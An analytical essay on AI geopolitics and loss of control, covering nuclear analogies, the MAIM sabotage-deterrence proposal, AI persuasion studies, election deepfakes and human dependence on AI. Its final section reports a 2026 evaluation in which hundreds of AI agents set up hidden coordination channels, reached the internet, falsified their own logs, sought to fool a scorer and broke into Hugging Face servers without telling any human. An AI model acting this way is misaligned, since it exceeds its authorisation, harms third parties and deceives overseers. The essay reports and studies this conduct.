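They were struck by how much the two enemies had agreed on. Neither superpower wanted other countries to have the bomb, which led to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968. Either could suffer if terrorists stole a weapon from the other, so the two discussed how they guarded their arsenals. Eventually neither could attack without being destroyed itself, which is known as *mutual assured destruction*, or MAD. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences, to avoid crises in which one side strikes because it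 thinks the other is about to.

Kissinger and Allison believed that only the United States and China could train the most sophisticated AI models, so they wanted to start with a private meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping around that November's Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco. Each would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting risks. A group of American and Chinese scientists would advise them. Formal negotiations would follow, and eventually an international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the United States, a commission would propose binding rules, including a requirement to test new models for extreme risks before release.

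They dismissed Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI and the psychologist Gary Marcus's call for a global regulator. They compared these bolder ideas to nuclear-era plans that had failed because they asked leading states to give up sovereignty. Under one such plan in 1946, the United States would have handed its bombs to a United Nations authority, but the Soviet Union refused. The comparison is fair for a global regulator but weak for a six-month pause, which would not permanently take power from anyone.

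### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The nuclear comparison fits the politics quite well. Two hostile governments can share an interest in survival and act on it without liking or trusting each other. The comparison also fits the materials, since governments can try to track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium.

Kissinger and Allison named three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies lead the development of AI, and they will give national interests too little weight. AI is digital, so inspectors can't count it the way they count missiles. It also moves too fast for lengthy negotiations. The dates in their article show how serious this last problem is. The Nonproliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, and the treaty on missile defences came 27 years after.

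But the most important difference for loss of control is that a warhead does not act on its own. It stays in its silo until someone launches it, and deterrence works by giving that person a reason not to. To prevent unauthorised launches, engineers fitted warheads with electronic locks that need a code, and a warhead will never look for a way around its lock. If an AI system pursues aims its owner never gave it, the owner may have made no decision that a rival could have deterred, and threatening Washington would not change the system's behaviour.

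The article mentions loss of control once, when Kissinger and Allison write that restraints must come before machines "begin to set their own objectives", which some experts then expected within five years. They use that prospect as a deadline for the talks. The agenda they suggest for the two leaders focuses on dangerous applications and exports, and loss of control would come up only if one of the leaders raised it.

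*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, draws a closer nuclear parallel with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that the first atomic test might accidentally ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk was acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, so the test went ahead. Nobody can yet calculate the risk of losing control of AI in the same way, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of 10 percent or more, over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

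### The three threats and three remedies of *Superintelligence Strategy*

Schmidt and his co-authors name three threats to national security: rival states, rogue actors and AI systems that escape human control.

They fear that AI could lead a rival state to a "superweapon". Some superweapons, such as an AI-enabled cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure, would let a state coerce others while nuclear deterrence still held. Others would undermine deterrence itself, for example by revealing where an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers are. A state with such weapons would have what they call a *strategic monopoly*, giving it control over its rivals' fate. They also warn that merely pursuing a superweapon could provoke an attack. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

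They largely share Suleyman's worry about rogue actors. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and they think a similar group with AI could do far worse. They also warn that AI may make attacks harder to trace, so a government that can't tell terrorists from a foreign power might retaliate against the wrong party.

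*Superintelligence Strategy* warns most strongly about losing control through an *intelligence recursion*, its term for AI research done entirely by AI systems. Its example is 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. The paper calls losing control "highly likely and the default" if people start such a process at full speed with today's safeguards. This is an unusually strong statement for a national-security paper co-written by a former chief executive of Google.

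The three proposed remedies are deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence is for rival states, which have a lot to lose and can respond to threats. Nonproliferation is for terrorists, who are less predictable. It would limit what they can get hold of by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into AI services. A chip could, for example, estimate its own location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut itself down in a country where it isn't allowed. Competitiveness means adopting AI in the economy and the armed forces, and making advanced chips at home in case of a crisis over Taiwan.

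None of the paper's remedies addresses only loss of control. The paper discusses monitoring automated AI research under nonproliferation, but it relies mainly on deterrence to keep anyone from starting a full recursion. Deterrence can work only if governments recognise a recursion in time.

They reject three other strategies. Lifting all restrictions would give dangerous capabilities to anyone. An American "Manhattan Project" to achieve a monopoly would be easy to spot by satellite and would provoke China to sabotage it or worse. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the capabilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger the pause. Nobody could verify that the other side had stopped, and they write that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged".

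This last argument applies only to a moratorium that nobody enforces. The paper's own scheme is intended to postpone superintelligence, which is much the same result as a moratorium with sabotage as the penalty for breaking it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

They call the scheme *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. States deter one another from a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it.

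*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that if a state might gain a strategic monopoly through superintelligence, its rivals can't safely rely on its promises. Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American assurance of peaceful use. The rivals will therefore want to stop the project, and the paper argues that they can, because the project needs huge data centres that are hard to hide and security at most AI companies is lax. Moving a data centre deep underground would make construction take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could strike during the work. A state that expects sabotage before it finishes has much less reason to try.

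Hendrycks and colleagues set out the possible attacks as a ladder, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Spying on a developer's staff, messages and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

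They think the standoff already exists and that states should make it safer. Each side should know the steps by which a conflict could escalate, so that it doesn't mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. Companies should build large data centres far from cities. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that reveal only whether a site follows the rules, would help states avoid attacking data centres that run only ordinary chatbots. Governments should also agree not to fortify their data centres, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

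Loss of control is a working premise of this argument. Let *x* be the chance that a rival's project reaches superintelligence, and *q* the chance that the rival then loses control of it. Let *D* be the harm to the other state if the rival keeps control and uses it to dominate, and *L* the harm if nobody is in control. The other state's expected loss is

x × [(1 − q) × D + q × L]

Hendrycks and colleagues hold that the state's survival is at stake either way. If *D* and *L* are about equally bad, *q* makes no difference, and the expected loss is *x* times the loss of the state. Beijing would then have as much to fear from an American laboratory that had solved alignment completely as from one that had not.

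The two harms are not really equal, as Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge when they call the death of everyone the worst foreseeable outcome of a race. Most people would also rather live in a defeated country than die. But the distinction between the harms explains why Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to object to a recursion. Britain has little reason to fear American domination, so *D* is small for Britain, but *L* is as large there as anywhere else. A government that dismissed loss of control could therefore accept much of MAIM as it applies to Beijing, but would have trouble explaining why London should object.

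Wang, the third author, has since become chief AI officer at Meta. In an essay of 22 November 2026, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote that he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. He warned against handing society over to AI and called for a path other than the default.

### Detecting a rival's project

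MAIM works only if states can tell what their rivals are building. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, pointed out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that companies currently make little effort to hide their work and need large, obvious data centres, but that both could change. A state might also see the evidence without understanding it. He thinks deterrence here needs common knowledge: everyone must believe that another major power takes superintelligence seriously, that it would act to stop a bid to build it, and that this would either succeed or end in total war. He doubts that many governments believe all of this.

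Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research institute RAND made a related objection in a commentary, which Mazarr later summarised in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They found it hard to imagine that intelligence on a rival's progress could be reliable enough to justify starting a war. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary by Jason Ross Arnold for AI Frontiers, also holds that MAIM assumes states can observe each other more reliably than they are likely to manage.

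Hendrycks and Khoja replied that intelligence agencies already spy on rival technology, and that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence more dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argued that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections.

MAIM's defenders are right that critics should not blame it for a danger that exists anyway, but this doesn't show that MAIM would work. It depends on states being able to see each other's AI projects. If they can't, it will probably fail, however bad the alternatives are. Inspections would help most, but a state that is hiding something has the most reason to refuse them. Other states could still learn something from a refusal, which counts in the proposal's favour.

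### Agreeing on a red line

Even a state with excellent spies has to know what to look for. Mowshowitz calls superintelligence much murkier than a nuclear bomb in its definition, threshold and implications, which makes it tempting for a government to pretend nothing is happening. The RAND commentary found no obvious threshold at which to attack. *Refining MAIM*, published by MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about loss of control, lists a clearly communicated red line among the conditions for deterrence and finds that MAIM in its current form does not meet those conditions. David Abecassis, who wrote the paper, also argued that a recursion might last only days or weeks, too short for anyone to respond.

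Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the paper does name a red line, the intelligence recursion. They cited projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and added that states could agree on earlier warning signs. They also denied that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid.

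The power grid is a poor comparison, because a national blackout is obvious to everyone. A recursion would take place inside a company's computers, and the company may approach it gradually. Anthropic, for example, claims that Claude already "leads" about a quarter of the company's AI research. People supervise that work, so it isn't a recursion as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. But if the share reached 60 or 90 percent, Chinese officials would have to decide whether the remaining supervision was meaningful, using the company's own numbers. This ambiguity can make a cautious rival stop early, but it can also let an overconfident one believe that it hasn't crossed the line yet.

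### Escalation

The RAND paper argued that the threat lacked credibility, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It warned that if governments did believe the threat, the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and a misreading could start a war. Mowshowitz also doubted that states could limit the fighting to AI. He expected missile strikes on data centres to lead to full-scale war, and thought milder sabotage might delay a project by a few months at best.

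Hendrycks and Khoja replied that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. Under MAIM, a state disables a project before it becomes dangerous, which they compared to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. They expect rational states to escalate anyway if they fail to cooperate. A known ladder of escalation would let a state signal alarm with a small action before trying a large one. They hope this arrangement will hold for "some years", until better verification is available.

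The comparison with Iran supports the idea that states attack dangerous projects, but it is less reassuring about what happens next, because China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Mowshowitz himself cites North Korea, which correctly gambled that no one would do enough to stop it from getting the bomb.

Another difficulty, raised in the RAND paper, is that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it. Suppose the prize is worth *P*, and sabotage succeeds with probability *s* and takes only the project from the builder. Ignoring the money spent, giving up yields nothing and racing yields an expected (1 − *s*) × *P*, so racing is better unless sabotage is certain. Deterrence therefore needs either an extra penalty for racing or a better offer to the state that holds back.

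The reply does offer something. Hendrycks and Khoja would tie the threat to especially risky methods such as recursion, so a state could continue with slower, safer work. If that work is worth *S*, restraint is the better choice when

S > (1 − s) × P

If the prize is worth ten times as much as the safe work, sabotage has to succeed more than 90 percent of the time to deter a government. That rate is hard to reach, especially if some sabotage only delays a project. The required rate is lower if leaders believe that a recursion would probably escape their control, because the prize is then worth less to them. MAIM is therefore most likely to deter governments that already fear misalignment.

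Mazarr prefers to reduce the fear that drives such attacks. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep investing so that neither falls decisively behind, and prepare their societies for AI-enabled disasters. He also wants them to disperse, conceal and harden their data centres, which is the opposite of what MAIM requires. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient.

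The choice depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, uneven across fields, with no single moment when a country wins. If he is right, no single advance is worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, in which case better-protected data centres might only help the leader complete it. The growth since 2023 in what AI systems can do on their own makes a recursion easier to imagine, but it doesn't show how quickly laboratory progress would turn into military power, because new weapons still have to be manufactured and field-tested.

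### What governments have done

No government has publicly adopted MAIM. American and Chinese leaders have moved slowly toward what Kissinger and Allison proposed. Kissinger and Allison had suggested that Biden and Xi discuss AI at their November 2023 summit. A year after that summit, the two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser at the time, described this in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) as the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on AI and national security.

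Donald Trump and Xi went further in late September 2026, when they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing welcomed the dialogue (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*). In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments aimed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents (Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, 2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*). He said they also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in control.

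Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and to launch no major operation without human involvement. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency reported Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", which goes beyond military decisions. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reported that the two leaders and Vladimir Putin also declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Kissinger and Allison had quoted Ronald Reagan's version of that line as a summary of mutual assured destruction.

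The competition continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump has said that he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI.

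The promise about military decisions guards against a commander who lets a machine decide, but it doesn't cover a company that loses control of a system during research. The incident channel could cover that case. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry without orders, the break-in would look to Chinese officials like an American attack, and an early call from Washington might stop them from retaliating. They would still have to decide whether to believe the call, since a government that had ordered the attack would also have reason to make it.

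## Risks to information and human understanding

Voters, doctors and ministers increasingly have to judge AI-related claims they can't check, as a Chinese official would if Washington called him about a runaway AI agent. This creates two separate dangers. People can use AI to deceive or persuade others, which is misuse. People can also come to depend on answers they can't check, which can happen without a malicious user or a misaligned system. Suleyman has written mainly about deception, while Kissinger and his co-authors worried more about dependence. Researchers have measured in some detail how persuasive AI is. Dependence is harder to measure, but it has more to do with loss of control.

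### Results without reasons

*The Age of AI* gives the example of halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers discovered with a machine-learning model. They trained the model on molecules whose effect on bacteria they already knew, then used it to search a much larger collection. They found a molecule that worked, but they could not learn from the model why it did.

Kissinger said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that such cases troubled him because people start from the AI's result without knowing what produced it, and it arrives faster than the mind can follow. In the Enlightenment, he said, reason dominated how people perceived the world. He thought some would interpret AI's results in a religious or mystical way. In *Genesis*, he and his co-authors warned of "a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority", a phrase quoted in Publishers Weekly's review.

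This worry about opacity is too broad. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they could do so safely because they could see its effects on patients. Similarly, a laboratory can test halicin on bacteria without understanding the model that identified it. Opacity matters most where nobody can test the answer separately. If a machine advises a government to raise interest rates or withdraw an army, the government can see what happens next but not what would have happened otherwise. Many government decisions are like this, so the narrower worry still covers the cases that *Genesis* is most concerned with.

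The book also asks whether networks of AI systems would be even harder to judge than single ones, and whether this would lead people "further into a cycle of passivity". Such a cycle could start when people stop checking answers that are nearly always right. They would then lose the skill of checking through lack of practice, and have to accept the answers whether they are right or not. This may have begun to happen to the clinicians who became worse at finding tumours after a few months with AI.

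In NPR's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025), Schmidt discussed an extreme possibility considered in *Genesis*, that a machine could be the philosopher king, the wise and absolute ruler of ancient political thought. He said someone would have to write its constitution, and he expected people to revolt against a perfect computer that told them what to do. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the book's warning about passivity, and Schmidt seems unsure which to expect. He also named two scenarios that particularly concerned him and his co-authors, in which people either worship AI or fight a war against it.

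*Genesis* considers changing people so that they can keep up if machines outpace them, by putting chips in their brains or even by breeding a hereditary line suited to working with AI. It judges this generally undesirable, because it could split humanity into lines of very unequal power, and people might not notice that they had merged with the machines. It concludes that people should instead make AI more like themselves while they still can.

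### Alignment and extinction in *Genesis*

The book treats alignment as making AI more like people. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie would prefer that no artificial general intelligence surpassing humanity emerge unless it is properly aligned, according to The Washington Times (2024). They reject training a system to understand people and then hoping it will respect them. They also think no single culture should dictate the morality of machines to the others, so each country's machines would learn different rules within some common limits.

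In an essay for Time, Schmidt and Mundie wrote that people would almost certainly have to use AI to control AI, since AI agents will coordinate in ways people can't understand. They expect the technical difficulties to be much smaller than the problem of choosing a moral code. Many safety researchers would call the technical problem the bigger one, because agreeing on values doesn't help if developers can't reliably get a system to adopt them.

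The book discusses extinction briefly and oddly. It notes that some people fear it, and raises the question of whether humanity should rebel if extinction is only a side effect of coevolution, the process by which species shape one another. It suggests that AI might be the main threat at first and then, ideally, a partner. In Time, Schmidt and Mundie called coexistence more likely than extinction or loss of control "if and only if we act now". Taken literally, this means that if nobody acts, those outcomes are at least as likely as coexistence, a much darker forecast than the essay's tone suggests.

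Peter McCluskey, who had found *The Coming Wave* vague about failure, made a similar complaint in his review of *Genesis*. He found it "hard to tell" whether the authors thought human extinction would be worse than the end of democracy. This matters for policy. If a government could make extinction less likely by giving a small, unelected body permanent control over AI, someone who thinks extinction is far worse might accept, but someone who thinks the two are about equally bad would refuse.

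The vagueness may come from valuing human character and self-government as well as survival, as the authors seem to do when they ask whether people changed beyond recognition would really have saved humanity. That position is defensible, but they would still need to say how much risk to survival they would accept for it. McCluskey did credit the book for citing Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the danger of superintelligence, without criticising them. He thought Kissinger's reputation would lead some political and military leaders to take the risks more seriously.

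Coleman, in *AI at the Crossroads of Geopolitics and Governance*, reports that *Genesis* raises the concern that totalitarian regimes will use AI to manipulate what people perceive. But Reiss (2025), in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, interprets the book as saying that the far larger risk is that people forfeit control over the economy, politics and war to something more intelligent.

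### Suleyman's ban on AI in elections

In a Fortune article, Suleyman (2023) put deception first. He asked readers to imagine a video of a presidential candidate using a racist slur, released three days before the election. The campaign denies it, nobody believes the denial, and the opponent wins. The video turns out to be a deepfake, a realistic AI forgery, that even the best detection software missed. He also feared "targeted, adaptive misinformation" that could manipulate even savvy voters.

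His remedy was to ban AI and chatbots from electioneering, "No ifs or buts", starting with the American election of 2024. He applied part of the ban to his own company, Inflection, saying in October 2023 that its chatbot, Pi, would not be allowed to advocate for any candidate, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Aims to Limit Chatbot Use in Voting and Elections* (2023).

The ban would work better on campaigns than on the forger in his example, because campaigns are easy to identify and hold to account, while a foreign agency that forges a video three days before the vote is already breaking the rules. It is also unclear whether "electioneering" includes a chatbot's answer to a voter who asks whom to vote for. Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from giving such advice in March 2026. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argued that the court needed to act but that a blanket ban went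 too far, since chatbots could make voting information more available to young people, who are more likely than older people to use them.

### How well AI persuades people

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint that has since been updated. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

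| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

Prizes of up to £1,000 gave the human experts good reason to try hard, and the debaters chose the topics. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

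AI was more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted the shift in opinion, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as much as accurate ones.

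In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser by 7 pence.

These effects had faded when the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect and the effect on donations were no longer detectable. The participants were also paid to sit through a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign that much time.

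In an earlier experiment on voting preferences, run before the 2024 American election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 people chat with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the shift was "not a huge effect", though larger than he would expect from campaign ads.

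A rough calculation shows why such results might not be visible in an election. If a share *r* of voters has a conversation that moves them by *e* points, and a share *k* of the effect lasts until polling day, the average voter moves by

r × e × k

Multiplying a tenth of voters by 3 points and by one third gives 0.1 points. An effect this small could decide only an extremely close race, and the other side can use the same tools. If half of all voters regularly discussed politics with a chatbot that favoured one side, the effect could be much larger, and the company that trained the chatbot would control it.

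The experiments give less support to the fear of targeted messages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, while personalising its messages had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. But these studies tailored the argument for a fixed position. Schmidt feared a demagogue who could "promise everything to everyone". That would mean changing the position for each voter, which the studies didn't test.

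### Elections from 2024 to 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, counted $50,000 worth of AI-made ads in the 2024 US election cycle, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026). The project estimated at least $187 million worth for the 2026 midterms. More than 90 percent of that supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to NPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026).

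The analysts NPR interviewed thought the ads had not been pivotal, but nobody knows how those Republicans would have done without them. Many of the ads were also obviously fake, including one that showed a Democratic candidate plotting inside a Trojan horse, so they provide little evidence about the convincing forgery that Suleyman feared. A Republican strategist told NPR that voters would be unable to spot AI ads by 2028.

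A case in Texas came closer to Suleyman's story. On 20 October, two weeks before the vote, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. It was probably made with AI and had links to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won anyway. The video may have lost him votes, but it didn't cause the upset that Suleyman's story describes.

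Counts of fake accounts can also mislead. UA.NEWS's *2026 U.S. Elections* reports that Cyabra, a company that monitors social media, suspected that about one in nine posts on six midterm races was inauthentic. Yet real users received 99.8 percent of the views on X, and the researchers had no evidence that the fake accounts changed any votes.

Chatbots also misinformed voters when nobody was trying to deceive anyone. Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit, put voters' questions to seven AI products. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. A third of Claude's answers to these questions were outdated or wrong. Anthropic replied that some safeguards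 may have been off because part of the testing bypassed the normal app, but the non-profit said it had compared results with and without the app and found them similar.

Overall error rates depend heavily on the test. According to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*, the same non-profit found a clear factual error in 5.1 percent of all answers, while a start-up called Forum AI found at least one error in almost 40 percent. A ban on electioneering would not prevent these mistakes, because a chatbot can give the wrong registration deadline without campaigning for anyone.

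Deception and dependence can reinforce each other. When the monitoring group NewsGuard asked about the Talarico video, Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim, though they later cited fact-checkers. Asking a chatbot whether a video is real may not help. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, in which chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracies, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, even ones they had made themselves.

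### Dependence and loss of control

A voter can look up a registration deadline on an official website. An official who relies on AI for a war plan or a budget may have no such source, and may also have less and less reason to look for one. Suppose that checking an answer costs *c*, that the answer is wrong with probability *p*, and that a wrong answer does harm *h*. Checking is worthwhile only if

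p × h > c

As AI improves, the chance of an error in its work (*p*) falls, while the effort needed to check that work (*c*) rises as it gets more complex. Sensible people will therefore check less, which may do little harm if the system is aligned.

People estimate *p* from past answers, but a misaligned system may answer well in every ordinary case and behave differently only in untested situations. Its record would then make people trust it too much. If people can't follow its reasoning, they also can't tell whether it recommended a policy for the country's benefit or for some other aim.

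The persuasion experiments suggest that people would be poor at noticing when an AI misleads them. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (correlation 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could use persuasion on the people who audit it. Auditors have advantages over someone in a short online chat, because they can take their time, look things up and run the system again. They could also limit how much the system writes to them, since AI lost its advantage over the debaters when the researchers slowed it down.

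Schmidt and Mundie's proposal to have AI control AI would speed up oversight, but someone would then have to check the supervising system. Checking it could be easier if it had a narrow task and were trained differently from the system it supervised, so that the two were unlikely to fail in the same way. If the same company built both and trained them on the same data, one system's approval would give an official little reason to trust the other.

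Officials who discover that a system is misaligned may still be unable to stop using it. *Genesis* warns that adopting a technology can create a dependence that is hard to undo. A tax office that has dismissed the staff who used to assess returns can't simply switch off the system that replaced them, so it would have lost control of the system even if the system never resisted being shut down.

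## Loss of control by misaligned AI

A tax office that can't replace its software has lost control of a system that does nothing to protect its own position. Safety researchers worry more about systems that act against the people trying to correct them. Their argument has five premises:

1. Training shapes how an AI system behaves, but it doesn't give the system aims that anyone can inspect.
2. A capable system with the wrong aims has reason to gain resources and resist correction.
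3. Tests may not reveal that its aims are wrong.
4. Competition pushes developers to go ahead anyway.
5. The resulting loss of control may be irreversible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the strongest version of this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die, and they want governments to shut down all research that could lead to it. In a Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) found the book intriguing but its thesis unproven. He thought it left open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would defeat humanity, and what would happen before anyone built one.

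Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has described a more moderate worry, without predicting disaster. She said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely increasingly on AI systems for their own safety work. Checking everything these systems produce slows progress, but checking less may give them the power to take over. On this view, developers need to work out when they can rely on AI systems, and a mistake could do great harm.

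The two versions need very different levels of confidence. Let *p*₁ to *p*₅ be the probabilities of the five premises, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist that he had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. For this argument alone to yield that figure, each premise would have to be about 99.9 percent certain, whereas a 10 percent chance of disaster requires only about 63 percent for each. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. A good objection to one premise can therefore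 undermine Yudkowsky's forecast and still leave a risk that most people would find unacceptable.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and, for this test, without internet access. It had switched off some safeguards to see the most the models could do. Most of the later trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

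OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that some of them may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck found ways to leave one another notes in a shared software store and to get onto the internet. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 percent were among those 198.

OpenAI invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both safety research groups. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including each agent's *chain of thought*, the text a model writes as it works through a problem.

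They found that about 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing it. But they had also read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer. Some tampered with the records of their own actions, leaving false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though all of these entries were small trials.

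Others looked for information about the scorer on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents joined in breaking into its systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. None of this improved their scores. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent got its flag, so the agents could have passed days earlier by handing in the flag they already had.

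No person ordered the attack, and many agents recognised that it went beyond their task. One wrote that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part and a few that limited what they did. One agent asked the others whether it could email a dataset's owner from a hacked account, and dropped the idea after another objected on ethical grounds. But more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack. Between three and six considered telling a human what was happening, but none did.

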